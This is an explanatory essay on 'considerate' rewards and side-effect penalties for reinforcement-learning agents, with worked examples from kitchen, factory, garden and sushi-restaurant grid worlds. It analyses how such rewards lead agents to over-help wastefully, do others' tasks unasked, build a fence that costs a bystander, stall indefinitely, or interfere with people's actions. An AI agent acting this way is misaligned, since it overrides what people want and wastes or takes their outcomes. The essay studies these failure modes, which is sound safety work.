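# Interference and over-helping by AI agents rewarded for raising what others can achieve

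## An agent rewarded for what others can achieve after it

Some AI safety researchers call an AI agent considerate if its reward depends partly on how well other people or agents can do after it has acted. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a machine that learns to cook in a kitchen shared with university students, who make their own meals after it has finished. If the machine is rewarded only for its own dish, it may leave the fridge open and the salt out of reach. Making its reward also depend on how well the students can do gives it a reason to shut the fridge, but can also give it a reason to do things nobody asked for, such as rearranging the shelves or starting someone else's dinner.

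*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) later moved the example to a dorm with a robot chef. To be considerate, the robot should clean up straight after cooking, leave some milk if others may need it, and avoid contaminating ingredients for students with severe allergies.

### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, using a number called the reward to signal success. At each step the agent is in a state, which in the kitchen would include where the salt is, whether the fridge is open and where the robot is. The agent takes an action, which leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each possible action. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest total reward over the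 whole run. A discount factor, written γ and usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards that come later. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its original value, and at γ = 1 it counts in full. The run ends when the agent reaches a terminal state, after which it receives no further reward.

A value function gives, for each state, the total reward an agent can expect to collect from there on. In the kitchen experiments of 2022, a cook loses 1 point for every action, so a state's value for the cook is minus the number of steps the meal will still take. Reward and value can differ sharply. The robot loses no points for leaving the fridge open as it walks away, but the state with the open fridge may be the worst one available for the next cook.

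Here, the *acting agent* is the AI agent whose reward the designer is choosing. *Attainable value* is the value that another person or agent can expect from the state the acting agent leaves behind.

### Side effects

Considerate rewards grew out of work on side effects, the changes an agent makes to the world that its task did not call for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also damage the electrical sockets or walls, and nobody can list every kind of damage beforehand. A reward based on one aspect of a large environment gives everything else no value, so a tiny gain on the task can outweigh major disruption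 elsewhere. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to be bad on average, since they disturb a status quo that may reflect what people want.

They wrote that designers really care about negative externalities, meaning harms to others. They did not think change was bad in itself: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Alamdari and colleagues started from this remark and defined negative side effects as those that impede the future wellbeing or agency of other agents.

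The remark gives only a reason not to penalize an agent for welcome effects. The aim that Amodei and colleagues stated alongside it was to make sure that an agent's actions do not harm other people's interests. Rewarding an agent for producing welcome effects needs a separate argument.

### The considerate reward

Alamdari and colleagues put the concern for others into the reward itself. Write s for the state before an action a, s′ for the state after it, and r₁(s, a, s′) for the acting agent's own reward. The new reward is:

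- α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′), if s′ is not terminal;
- α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · F(s′), if s′ is terminal.

The agent therefore receives its own reward at every step and, on reaching a final state, one extra reward or penalty that depends on F, a summary of how well others can do from there. This extra part is the considerate term. The paper calls both α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". With α₁ held at 1, only α₂ sets the weight on others, so *caring coefficient* will mean α₂ from here on. The agent is oblivious to everyone else when α₂ = 0, and it ignores its own task reward when α₁ = 0.

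The caring coefficient sets how much of its own reward the agent will give up for a given gain to others. An experiment in an earlier preprint, *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), illustrates this, although its two agents worked at the same time and the first received a share of the second's reward at every step. Both needed the only key to a simulated factory. When the first agent walked off with the key, it scored −24 and the other scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by one point and raised the other's by 90, to −33. Returning it was therefore worthwhile for the first agent once the coefficient passed 1/90, or about 0.011, which is the threshold the preprint reports. Above a coefficient of 1, the first agent let the other use the key first. The first then scored −33 and the other −25, which left the total unchanged at −58.

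F has to summarize the prospects of people whose aims the agent does not know for certain. The designer supplies a finite set of possible value functions V and a probability P(V) for each. The set may stand for several people, for several guesses about one person, or for some mixture of the two. Alamdari and colleagues gave three versions of F:

- **Expected value:** F(s′) = Σ P(V) · V(s′), the average over all the value functions, weighted by probability.
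- **Worst case:** F(s′) = min V(s′), the lowest value that any V with a probability above zero gives to the final state.
- **Capped expected value:** F(s′) = Σ P(V) · min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the initial state. Each V counts at its level in the final state or its level at the start, whichever is lower.

The preprint's reason for the worst-case version was that it may help to avoid rare disasters, which an average can hide.

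An example with invented numbers makes the differences easier to see. Suppose the next cook is Ana with probability 3/4 and Ben with probability 1/4. If the robot changes nothing, Ana needs 8 steps to make her meal and Ben needs 12. The robot could put the salt beside Ana's usual spot, which would reduce her steps to 4 but increase Ben's to 14. It could instead sort the shelves, which would save each of them 2 steps.

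| What the robot leaves behind | Ana | Ben | Expected value | Worst case | Capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen as found | −8 | −12 | −9 | −12 | −9 |
| Salt beside Ana | −4 | −14 | −6.5 | −14 | −9.5 |
| Shelves sorted | −6 | −10 | −7 | −10 | −9 |

The expected-value version gives the robot 2.5 points (times the caring coefficient) for moving the salt, even though Ben loses by it. The worst-case version deducts 2 points for the same act, because Ben was already the worse off. Both versions give 2 points for sorting the shelves. The capped version gives nothing for sorting them and deducts half a point for moving the salt, because it leaves out Ana's gain, which would otherwise offset Ben's loss.

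So the expected-value and worst-case versions can both reward help, though the worst-case version does so only when the help reaches whoever has the lowest value. Both also penalize the agent for lowering attainable value, while the capped version only penalizes. Alamdari and colleagues wrote that their first two versions may lead the agent to cause "positive side effects"; in one of their simulated kitchens, the agent preheated an oven it had no use for. In another simulation, six agents all wanted to play with the same doll, and each came in by a different entrance. Under the expected-value version with a caring coefficient of 10, the first agent's best choice was to leave the doll as near as possible to the majority of the agents. Under the worst-case version, it was to leave the doll where it suited the agent furthest away.

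### Whose abilities, and which policy

In an earlier paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) rewarded an agent for its own ability to carry out possible future tasks. They argued that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else afterwards in the same place. Each task is to reach some goal state, and its value is γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the best possible policy needs to get there (or the average of γᴺ, if chance plays a part). All possible goal states count as equally likely. If the agent breaks the vase, every task that needs an intact vase falls to a value of zero, however well the agent acts later. The researchers set the weight on future tasks as high as they could while still letting the agent finish its current one.

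Alamdari and colleagues showed that, without discounting, their own reward reduces to the basic form of this one when every value function in the set belongs to the acting agent and assumes that the agent follows its best policy.

Their kitchen experiments show why it matters whose abilities the agent considers. They compared the expected-value version, at a caring coefficient of 1, with an agent that had no considerate term and with a stand-in for the method of Krakovna and colleagues, in which the agent imagined doing the next cook's task itself. When the ingredients came from the fridge, the agent with no considerate term left the door open and spoiled the remaining food, while the other two each took one extra step to close it. In a second kitchen, there was peanut contamination and the next cook had an allergy. The stand-in agent, which had no allergy, cleaned the room in one step, and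 the next cook still could not cook. The expected-value agent took two steps to disinfect it. In a third kitchen, the stand-in agent, which was tall, put the salt back on the top shelf, so the shorter cook after it needed one extra step.

These experiments used hand-built grid worlds from 2022, and in the kitchens the acting agent knew the next cook's value function for certain. They show what the reward does when the agent's guess about others is right, but not how often the guess would be right.

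The choice of policy matters as much as the choice of person. Value under a fixed policy is what someone will get if they keep behaving as the designer assumes, including their habits and mistakes. Value under the best policy is what they would get by acting as well as the state allows. Best-policy value is never below fixed-policy value for the same person and state, but a change to the world can raise one and lower the other. In another invented case, a cook always walks four steps from the door to the shelf for the salt, and looks elsewhere only if the shelf is empty. A robot moves the salt to the counter, which is on the way to the shelf and one step from the door. Under the best policy, the trip shrinks from four steps to one. Under the cook's habit, it grows to seven, because the cook walks four steps to the empty shelf and three back. A robot rewarded for best-policy value would therefore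 move the salt, while one rewarded for fixed-policy value would leave it on the shelf.

Neither measure is clearly right. In a model where everyone sees the full state, best-policy value is calculated as if the cook knew where the salt had gone. Fixed-policy value is meant to reflect how people actually act, but it relies on the designer's beliefs about that. The two measures are equal when the assumed policy is the best one, as it was in the doll simulation.

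### What the 2022 model assumes

In the 2022 model, nobody else acts until the acting agent has finished. This keeps the mathematics simple, but it also means that nobody can tell the agent to leave something alone while it is working. In the preprint, Alamdari and colleagues called this arrangement a simplification and acknowledged that the world does not generally work this way. They gave the example of a household robot working while the residents are out as a case that comes reasonably close.

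The others also follow fixed policies. Alamdari and colleagues defended this as pragmatic, because an AI agent often cannot compel people to cooperate and should be considerate anyway. But the model therefore cannot represent people who adapt to the agent, such as a student who stops learning to cook because the robot always gets there first, or who starts hiding the salt from it.

The approach depends most on the third assumption, that the designer already has a probability distribution over value functions. The preprint did not explain how to acquire a realistic distribution or compute with it, beyond suggesting observation, simulation or crowdsourcing. According to the 2022 paper, an inaccurate distribution may reward behaviour that fails to accommodate others or even harms them. Even accurate value functions may use different scales. One person's rewards may be in the hundreds while another's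 are in single digits, and the caring coefficients correct for this only roughly.

An agent may also do better under this reward by never finishing, because the considerate term arrives only at the end and is often negative. For the expected-value version, Alamdari and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish. Under those conditions, the negative rewards of an endless run add up without limit, so they outweigh any final penalty.

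Within these limits, the two-sided versions protect the next cook, but they also keep rewarding the agent after the fridge is shut and the counter is clean, for as long as anyone's prospects could still be improved. Which incentives does rewarding an agent for other people's gains create, and can designers remove them without losing the protection against harm?

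## Why paying for others' gains produces wasteful help

A two-sided considerate term rewards the agent for others' gains and penalizes it for their losses. When the agent helps, it gives up some of its own reward and receives the others' gains multiplied by the caring coefficient. If the coefficient is high enough, the agent will help even when it loses more than the others gain, which lowers the group's total.

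### The break-even rule

The rule for this trade follows from the considerate reward, though the papers on that reward do not spell it out. Assume no discounting and a weight of 1 on the agent's own reward. Helping lowers the agent's own reward by c points and raises F, the summary of others' prospects, by b points. With a caring coefficient of α, helping changes the agent's total by αb − c, so the agent helps when αb is greater than c. The combined total of the agent and the others changes by b − c, so the help is wasteful when b is less than c.

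Both conditions hold when b lies between c/α and c. No such b exists if α is 1 or less, so with correct value functions, wasteful help requires α above 1. For example, if c = 4, b = 1 and α = 5, the agent walks four extra steps to save someone else one step. The agent gains 5 × 1 − 4 = 1 point, but the combined total falls by 3.

A low coefficient instead makes the agent refuse some worthwhile help. At 1/2, it won't spend 4 points to save someone 6, because it values those 6 points at only 3. The rule matches both thresholds in the factory experiment where two agents worked at the same time, which were 1/90 for returning the key and 1 for letting the other agent go first.

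The argument extends from single acts to whole policies. Let A be the agent's own total under some policy and B the value of F at the end. The agent maximizes A + αB, which at α = 1 is the combined total, so no other coefficient can produce a higher total. Suppose the agent's best policy gives (A₁, B₁) at some coefficient α of 1 or more, and (A₂, B₂) at a higher one. Comparing the two choices shows that B₂ is at least B₁. The first policy is best at α, so A₁ − A₂ is at least α(B₂ − B₁), and therefore at least B₂ − B₁. Raising the coefficient beyond 1 therefore never raises the combined total and may lower it.

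The threshold of 1 applies when the probabilities in F express uncertainty about who comes next. If four students will all use the kitchen and the designer gives each a probability of 1/4, F is an average, so saving one student a step raises F by a quarter of a point. A coefficient of 4 then gives each student the same weight as the agent.

### Preheating the oven

The 2022 kitchen experiments included one case of pure help, called Cookies. The next cook wanted to bake, and preheating the oven took two steps, one to turn it on and one to wait. The acting agent had no use for the oven. Alamdari and colleagues found that, at a coefficient of 1, it took one extra step to turn the oven on, which saved the next cook two steps. The agent without a considerate term left the oven off.

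This help was not wasteful, because it raised the combined total by one step. But the agent knew for certain that the next cook would bake. If the next cook wants a hot oven only one time in ten, the expected saving drops to 0.2 steps, and at a coefficient of 1 the agent leaves the oven alone. At a coefficient of 10, the agent expects to gain 2 points from the saving and lose 1 for the step it uses, so it turns the oven on every time. The step achieves nothing nine times out of ten, and the combined total falls by 0.8 on average.

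This calculation assumes that an unwanted hot oven doesn't delay the next cook. If switching it off takes a step, the expected gain becomes 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7, and the agent leaves the oven off at any positive coefficient. A designer who models the baking but not the step of switching the oven off would get an agent that preheats it every day.

Even a coefficient of 1 does not prevent wasteful help if the value functions are wrong. If the designer believes the next cook will bake six times in ten, the expected saving is 1.2 steps, so the agent preheats the oven. But if the cook actually bakes one time in ten, preheating again loses 0.8 steps on average.

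### Carrying materials for a successor

Wasteful help also occurred in an experiment in Craft-World, a simulated factory laid out as a grid with a toolshed, a materials shop and one key. In the version where the agents take turns, each enters by the door at the top left and must use wood, a hammer and the key to make a box before leaving. The first agent receives the expected-value version of the considerate reward, while the second follows a fixed policy that serves only its own reward.

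The first agent can help by returning the key, leaving it near the door where its successor will come in, or carrying extra wood and an extra hammer to the factory. It loses 1 point for every action and a further 12 for leaving extra wood. Alamdari and colleagues trained the agent with coefficients from 0 to 7, in steps of 0.01.

When the coefficient was 0, the first agent left with the key and the second could not make its box. At low positive coefficients, the first agent returned the key on its way to the exit, which took little or no extra effort and helped the second a great deal. At higher coefficients, it began hauling materials for the second agent, which could have done this itself with the same or less effort. The average reward of the two fell. In the 2022 paper's words, "Too much caring does not yield maximal reward for the collective!"

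The break-even rule explains this pattern. If a delivery lowers the agent's own reward by 12 points, an agent with a coefficient of 7 breaks even once the delivery saves the successor about 1.7 points. The preprint reported that some middle coefficient gave the highest combined reward, which is expected if a coefficient of 1 maximizes the total. It also reported that under the other versions of the reward, too, the acting agent's own reward stayed level or fell as the coefficient rose, while the others' reward stayed level or rose.

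All of this depends on the successor keeping to a fixed policy. When other people adjust to what an altruist does, even well-weighted concern for others can backfire. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies road networks where some drivers are completely altruistic and the rest are selfish. In the worst case, the resulting traffic is more congested than if every driver were selfish. The potential harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it disappears as the share approaches zero or one. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) looks for conditions under which altruists are certain to reduce total congestion. Both papers study crowds of drivers, and the 2020 results are worst cases, so they don't estimate how often a household robot would do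 harm. They do show that the guarantee at a coefficient of 1 may fail once other people respond.

### The garden fence

Designers can also give each person a separate weight, so that the considerate term is a weighted sum of everyone's expected value. In a 2024 paper, Alamdari and colleagues tried this with three agents, Alice, Bob and the acting agent, who all want to get from the same starting point to the same exit and each lose 1 point per step. Alice has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if someone walks through it. The acting agent gives a weight of 1 to its own reward and to Bob's.

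The acting agent walked through Alice's garden when the weight on her was 0 and took the longer path around it when the weight was 1. When the weight was 10, the agent gave up 50 points to build a fence, and Bob had to take the longer path too.

Bob takes d extra steps. If the acting agent would have avoided the garden anyway, the fence's only effect is to keep Bob out.

| Effect of the fence | Unweighted | Weight | Weighted |
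|---|---|---|---|
| Alice keeps her flowers | +20 | 10 | +200 |
| The acting agent builds the fence | −50 | 1 | −50 |
| Bob takes the longer path | −d | 1 | −d |
| Sum | −30 − d | | 150 − d |

When Alice's weight was 1, the acting agent chose to take the detour, so the detour must lose it fewer points than the 20 it spares her. Assuming Bob's detour is about as long, the weighted sum is well above zero, but the unweighted sum is well below it. The fence becomes worthwhile for the agent once Alice's weight passes (50 + d)/20, where d is the number of points lost to the detour. This threshold is between 2.5 and 3.5.

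A fence can be worthwhile if it keeps out enough people. If the detour takes two extra steps, each person kept out is a net gain of 18 points, and three people are enough to make up for building the fence. In the experiment, Bob was the only person to keep out, so the fence was wasteful.

Unequal weights can lead the agent to help one person at a greater loss to another. When everyone else has the same weight, the agent gives up its own reward only if the others gain as a group, so any waste comes out of the agent's own reward. With a weight of 10 on Alice and 1 on Bob, the agent would still build the fence if it made Bob take 149 extra steps, because 200 − 50 − 149 leaves the agent 1 point ahead. This can happen even when no weight is above 1. Suppose Alice has a weight of 1 and Bob a weight of 0.1, and an act saves Alice 2 points, takes 9 from Bob and doesn't affect the agent's own reward.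 The agent counts 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 and goes ahead, although the combined total falls by 7. The threshold of 1 therefore holds only when the agent gives everyone else equal weight.

A similar problem arises in economic regulation. *Incentive Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization Under Individual Rationality in Noncooperative Dynamical Systems* (Yan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) models a regulator who taxes some self-interested agents and subsidizes others. The payments must sum to zero, and no agent may end up worse off than before. In the paper's numerical examples, giving one agent priority could make it impossible to benefit anyone. The payments only move money between agents, so any gain must come from higher unweighted total welfare, which the regulator no longer maximizes once it favours one agent.

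### Doing other people's tasks for them

Carrying materials to the factory for another agent in Craft-World is an example of pre-solving, which means completing all or part of another's task before they come to it. The considerate reward encourages this because a value function depends only on the state. The second agent's value is the same whether the first agent carried the wood to the factory or the wood was there from the start. Closing a fridge that the agent opened itself and chopping vegetables for a stranger's dinner both increase F.

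At the extreme, this incentive leads the robot to do the whole task. Suppose a student needs 12 steps to make a meal and loses 1 point per step. The student's value is −12 before the meal is made and 0 afterward, so a robot that makes the meal first raises it by 12. A robot that also needs 12 steps breaks even at a coefficient of 1 and cooks at any higher coefficient. A robot that needs only 6 steps cooks at any coefficient above 1/2. This counts as efficient because it saves 6 steps overall, even if the student was looking forward to cooking and would have told the robot to stop.

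In principle, a correct value function would include the student's enjoyment. If the student gained 2 points for every step spent cooking, the unmade meal would be worth +12 to them after deducting the steps, and the finished meal would be worth nothing. Cooking it would then reduce the robot's reward. But a reward that depends only on whether a goal has been reached cannot include enjoyment of the work. In the method of Krakovna and colleagues, for example, a future task is worth most when it is already complete.

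Their method also weakens the incentive by treating every possible state as an equally likely goal. Finishing one task usually moves the world away from other goals, so the gain on that task is offset by losses on others. The cookie example had no such losses because the agent was certain of a single next task. Replacing a broad guess with an accurate forecast of what someone is about to do makes the agent's help more precise, but also strengthens its incentive to do the task for them.

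### Points on different scales

The break-even rule compares the agent's points with other people's, so it needs a common unit. The kitchen experiments had one, because every cook lost 1 point per action. Without a common unit, a weight of 1 has no fixed meaning. If the designer records Alice's loss as 200 instead of 20, the agent builds the same fence with a weight of 1 that it built before with a weight of 10.

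Observing Alice does not reveal which number is right, because multiplying all of her rewards by 10 leaves her own best policy, and so her behavior, unchanged. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledged that comparing people's rewards is a classic philosophical problem.

One way to put people on a common scale would be to rescale each person's values to run from 0 to 1. That would treat the gap between best and worst outcomes as the same size for everyone. If Ben's worst outcome is an allergic reaction and Ana's is an unsalted dinner, both would count as a loss of one point.

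The worst-case version of F also depends on the zero point of each person's scale. Suppose one cook needs 30 steps to make a stew and another needs 5 to make toast, so their values are −30 and −5. If the agent hides the bread and the toast now takes 20 steps, the stew cook's value is still the lowest, so the agent loses no points. The expected-value version would penalize the agent, because it adds up changes in value, and adding a constant to someone's values doesn't affect those changes.

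The same uncertainty makes it harder to say what counts as "wasteful". A designer may think that a robot's minute matters a tenth as much as a student's, and so choose a coefficient of 10. Using four robot steps to save a student one step is then sensible, and the waste begins only above 10 robot steps per student step saved. This defence applies to the robot's own effort, which was most of the extra effort the fence caused, but not to Bob's detour, because Bob's steps are presumably worth as much as anyone's.

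### An incentive never to finish

The proof that an agent with the expected-value version will finish its run requires, among other things, no discounting and a negative reward at every step. Two small examples, again with invented numbers, show how the agent can gain by stalling when either condition fails.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the next cook's value is −30. With a coefficient of 1, an agent that finishes on its next step receives −1 + 0.9 × (−30) = −28. An agent that wanders around the kitchen forever loses 1 point per step, but with discounting its losses total only −10. Wandering is better for the agent at any coefficient above 1/3. Giving more weight to the next cook's value can therefore keep that cook out of the kitchen forever. The reward doesn't penalize the agent for making the next cook wait, because the model assumes that others start only after the agent has finished.

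Now suppose there is no discounting, but the agent can stand still without losing points. Serving its dish would earn it 10 points and end the run, and the next cook's value is −12. Serving the dish therefore gives 10 − 12 = −2, while standing still gives 0, so the agent stands still.

A designer could add a constant to F large enough to make it positive. Without discounting, this changes the reward for every final state by the same amount, so the agent ranks those states as before but no longer has a reason to stall. With discounting, a positive reward is worth more the sooner it arrives, so the agent may skip worthwhile help to finish sooner.

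Krakovna and colleagues avoided the problem differently. Their agent receives the full future-task reward at a terminal state and a fraction 1 − γ of it at every earlier step. If the agent stays forever in a state where the full reward is R, it receives (1 − γ)R at each step, and the discounted sum is R. It would receive the same amount by finishing there at once, so the future-task reward gives it no reason to stall.

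## What counts as interference

Interference is defined by why the agent acts, unlike wasteful help, which is measured by the points it gains and loses. The idea goes back to *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), in which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalized for irreversible changes to its surroundings has a reason to stop people from making them. If someone is about to eat a meal, the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the meal away. Krakovna and colleagues turned this observation into a formal definition in 2020.

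### The definition

The definition starts from a baseline policy, the agent's default course of action, such as doing nothing. The 2020 paper assumes that the agent should depart from this default only to complete its current task, so a departure for any other purpose is interference. To find out whether an added reward encourages such departures, a designer can proceed as follows:

1. Set the task reward to zero in every state and leave the rest of the world as it is. The agent now receives only the added reward, r_aux.
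2. For each policy π, calculate W_π(s₀) = E[Σ γᵏ · r_aux(s_k)], the total added reward that the agent can expect from the initial state s₀, with later rewards discounted.
3. Compare these totals with that of the baseline policy, π′. If any policy has W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀), there is an interference incentive.

Without a task, the agent can gain only the added reward by leaving the baseline, so if another policy scores higher, the added reward must be the reason.

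Any positive weight on the added reward gives the same answer, because the weight multiplies every score equally. Once the agent has a task again, the weight matters, as in the break-even rule.

### A world with two states

The 2020 paper illustrates the definition with a world of two states, x₀ and x₁, which one could think of as a full plate and an empty one. The agent starts in x₀. Action a permanently changes the world to x₁, and action b keeps it in x₀. The baseline policy always takes action a, so the world changes to x₁ by default.

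The added reward here is the basic future-task reward. At each step, the agent receives β(1 − γ) times the average value of its possible future tasks, where β is the weight. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the future task is equally likely to require x₀ or x₁. A task is worth 1 if the world is already in the required state, 0.9 if that state is one step away, and 0 if it cannot be reached.

| Current state | Task requiring x₀ | Task requiring x₁ | Average | Added reward per step |
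|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₀ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.095β |
| x₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.05β |

If the agent blocks the change, it receives 0.095β at every step, which adds up to 0.95β after discounting. If it follows the baseline, it receives 0.095β once and 0.05β at every later step, which adds up to 0.545β. Blocking the change earns 0.405β more, so the agent has an interference incentive.

The agent gains from blocking the change because blocking delays one task by only a step, while allowing the change makes the other task impossible. The gain is γβ(P₀ − (1 − γ)P₁), where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities that x₀ and x₁ are the goal. The incentive to block disappears only if x₁ is at least ten times as likely as x₀ when γ = 0.9, or at least a hundred times as likely when γ = 0.99.

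If the agent could turn x₁ back into x₀ in one step, both states would have an average of 0.95, and with equal probabilities the agent would have no reason to block anything. The incentive to block arises here because the change, like eating a meal, is permanent.

### The sushi restaurant

To test for interference, Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world representing a restaurant with a conveyor belt. Each time the agent acts, the belt moves a dish of sushi one square to the right. If the dish reaches the end, a hungry person eats it. The agent's task is to reach a goal square, but it can also knock the dish off the belt by stepping into the dish's square.

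In the 2018 version, the agent needed the same number of steps whether or not it disturbed the dish. An agent with no added reward usually left the dish alone, but not always, because it had no reason to take or avoid it. The 2020 version removed this ambiguity by making every path that disturbed the dish longer than the fastest path. An agent trained to maximize its reward would therefore disturb the dish only if the added reward made up for the extra steps.

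The researchers trained the agents by Q-learning, which estimates through trial and error how much total reward each action leads to. Training in the restaurant lasted 50,000 episodes. The agents stopped exploring at random for the last 1,000, and the researchers counted interference in those episodes. They ran 10 trials with different random seeds for agents that used exact values for future tasks, and 50 for agents that estimated these values with a small neural network.

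The baseline version rewards the agent only for future tasks that would also have been possible after following the baseline policy. The researchers proved that this removes the incentive to interfere in worlds without chance events. With exact values, the agent interfered once per episode without a baseline policy and never with one. With estimated values, it interfered an average of 0.64 times per episode without a baseline policy and 0.05 times with one.

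The researchers also tested the agents in a world where a box blocked the way to the goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushed the box into a corner, where it was stuck for good. A slightly longer path left it movable. The results for agents with exact values show that interference and side effects can occur separately:

| Added reward | Interference per episode (sushi) | Side effects per episode (box) |
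|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 |
| For future tasks, no baseline policy | 1 | 0 |
| For future tasks, with baseline policy | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the second row left the sushi alone only because the added reward was always zero. The belt made it impossible to return to the starting state, whatever the agent did. In the box world, pushing the box in either direction also ruled out a return to the start, and the agent took the shortest path. Among the agents with estimated values, adding a baseline policy nearly eliminated interference but left side effects in the box world at 0.22 per episode.

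These results show that the incentive can change behaviour, but give little evidence of how strong it would be elsewhere. The researchers used the highest weight the task allowed, and the detour sacrificed little reward, since each extra step reduced the value of reaching the goal by only 1% at the discount factor of 0.99 used for the exact agents.

Chance events complicate the definition. Krakovna and colleagues imagined a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should let this happen, and should not break the vase in the other 90% of cases. An agent that fails at both, saving the vase in the one case out of ten and breaking it in one of the other nine, leaves as many vases intact on average as an agent that does nothing. The researchers therefore suggested requiring the baseline policy to be the best one for each possible sequence of chance events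 separately. In a simulation, a designer can replay the same sequence with a different policy, but it is unclear how to do this in the real world.

### Help that counts as interference

The same test applies to the two-sided considerate term. In the kitchen experiment by Alamdari and colleagues, the agent preheated an oven for the next cook. One possible baseline policy is to walk straight out of the kitchen. The baseline has to end the run because the agent receives the considerate term only then. If the agent's own reward is zero and there is no discounting, any policy that ends the run scores αF, where α is the caring coefficient and F is the summary of others' prospects. Preheating saves the next cook two steps, so it scores 2α more than walking out. By the 2020 definition, this is an interference incentive, even if the cook is very glad the oven is hot.

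The test finds an incentive at any positive coefficient because it sets the agent's own reward to zero, which removes the point the agent would lose by turning the oven on. At a coefficient of 0.1, for example, the test finds an incentive even though an agent with its normal reward would leave the oven alone.

More generally, a two-sided term creates an interference incentive whenever the agent could leave F higher than its default does. Few defaults would avoid this incentive, since a robot that walks straight out of a kitchen could nearly always have raised F by wiping the counter first. The same condition also covers the incentive never to finish when the next cook's value is negative.

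A considerate term would change the agent's behaviour in the sushi restaurant, but might not stop it from taking the dish. In the experiment, the agent took the dish because its added reward measured what it could do later itself. If the added reward depended on the customer's value instead, the agent would lose points for depriving the customer of a meal. But suppose a second customer is sitting away from the belt, and the dish is worth 3 points to the first customer and 5 to the second. If the agent gives both the same weight, it gains by carrying the dish from the first to the second, even though the first loses their dinner.

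### Is the definition too broad?

Calling something "interference" is usually a criticism, and preheating an oven for a grateful baker hardly deserves one. adamShimi raised a similar objection when commenting on *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), a post about penalizing agents for their effects on the world, by asking whether the penalty shouldn't take into account how good the default is. The agent should be penalized for changing a good default, but it should act differently if the default is that a pedestrian dies.

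Vika replied that the baseline describes what happens by default, which may not be what should happen. It is meant to exclude effects that the agent did not cause. Specifying what should happen would usually require human input for each environment, which this approach tries to avoid. Vika compared doing nothing to never having deployed the agent, and said that the agent isn't responsible if someone dies in the meantime.

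This comparison is most convincing for an agent that people could easily have done without, and less so once they rely on it. A peer reviewer of Krakovna and colleagues objected that doing nothing could be the worst option in many settings, such as self-driving cars. For a car already in traffic, doing nothing is very different from never having left the garage. The 2020 paper left the choice of baseline policy to future work.

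The reply does justify the definition as a description. A designer who has the added reward, a baseline policy and a model of the world can check for an interference incentive without knowing what anyone wants. If the definition also depended on whether the default was good, applying it would require accurate information about people's wishes, which designers often lack.

But if the definition is neutral, finding an interference incentive does not prove that anything is wrong. Suppose a pan catches fire on a stove that the robot isn't using. Turning off the stove would be interference unless the fire threatened the robot's own task. A designer who removed every interference incentive would also remove the robot's reason to turn off the stove.

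### The same oven in four cases

The definition depends on the agent's purpose, so the same physical change may or may not be interference. Suppose a robot leaves an oven hot. It may have heated the oven for its own roast, or only because of the considerate term in its reward. The next cook may want to bake, or may have planned to let dough rise in a cool oven.

| | Heated for the robot's own roast | Heated only because of the considerate term |
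|---|---|---|
| Next cook wants to bake | Welcome side effect | Interference that is welcome help |
| Next cook needs a cool oven | Harmful side effect | Interference that does harm |

Neither case with the roast is interference, because the robot heated the oven to complete its task. Some changes made for a task are not side effects. Krakovna and colleagues gave two examples in 2018. If a robot breaks a vase in its path while crossing a room, that is a side effect, because it could have crossed without breaking the vase. If it breaks eggs to make an omelette, that is an intended effect, because it can't make the omelette otherwise. The robot does both for its task, so neither is interference.

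Alamdari and colleagues instead used harm to others as the criterion. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) likewise defined negative side effects by their effect on other agents' agency. Under a definition based on harm, ruining the dough is a negative side effect whatever the robot's reason for heating the oven.

These definitions lead to different remedies. If a designer penalizes harm, the robot has a reason to protect the dough and can still preheat the oven for the baker. If the designer only removes interference incentives, the robot no longer heats the oven for anyone else, but may still ruin the dough while cooking its roast. Penalizing harm also fails to protect the dough if the robot wrongly believes the next cook wants to bake.

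A robot may also have both reasons. If it needs the oven for a roast and the next cook wants to bake, it still has an interference incentive under the formal test, because the test doesn't account for what the task requires. A further check, which is not part of the 2020 definition, is to remove the considerate term and see what the robot still does. It would still heat the oven for its roast, so heating the oven is not interference. If it would no longer come back afterwards to set the right temperature for cookies, then coming back was interference.

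The formal test can also miss a departure from the default. Suppose the robot opens the fridge to get its ingredients and closes it only for the next cook's sake. Closing it does nothing for the robot's task, so it fits the informal description of interference. But if the task reward is zero, the robot has no reason to open the fridge, and the test detects no incentive to close it. Because the test compares policies from the initial state, it can miss an incentive that appears only after the agent has begun its task. Closing the fridge is a case of offsetting, or undoing an effect of one's own task, and here everyone wants the robot to do it.

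### Interrupting someone at work

The oven cases all concern what the next cook finds on arrival. But a robot can also get in the way of someone who is already cooking, for instance by taking the knife while a student is chopping onions. The 2022 considerate model cannot represent this, because in that model nobody else acts until the robot has finished.

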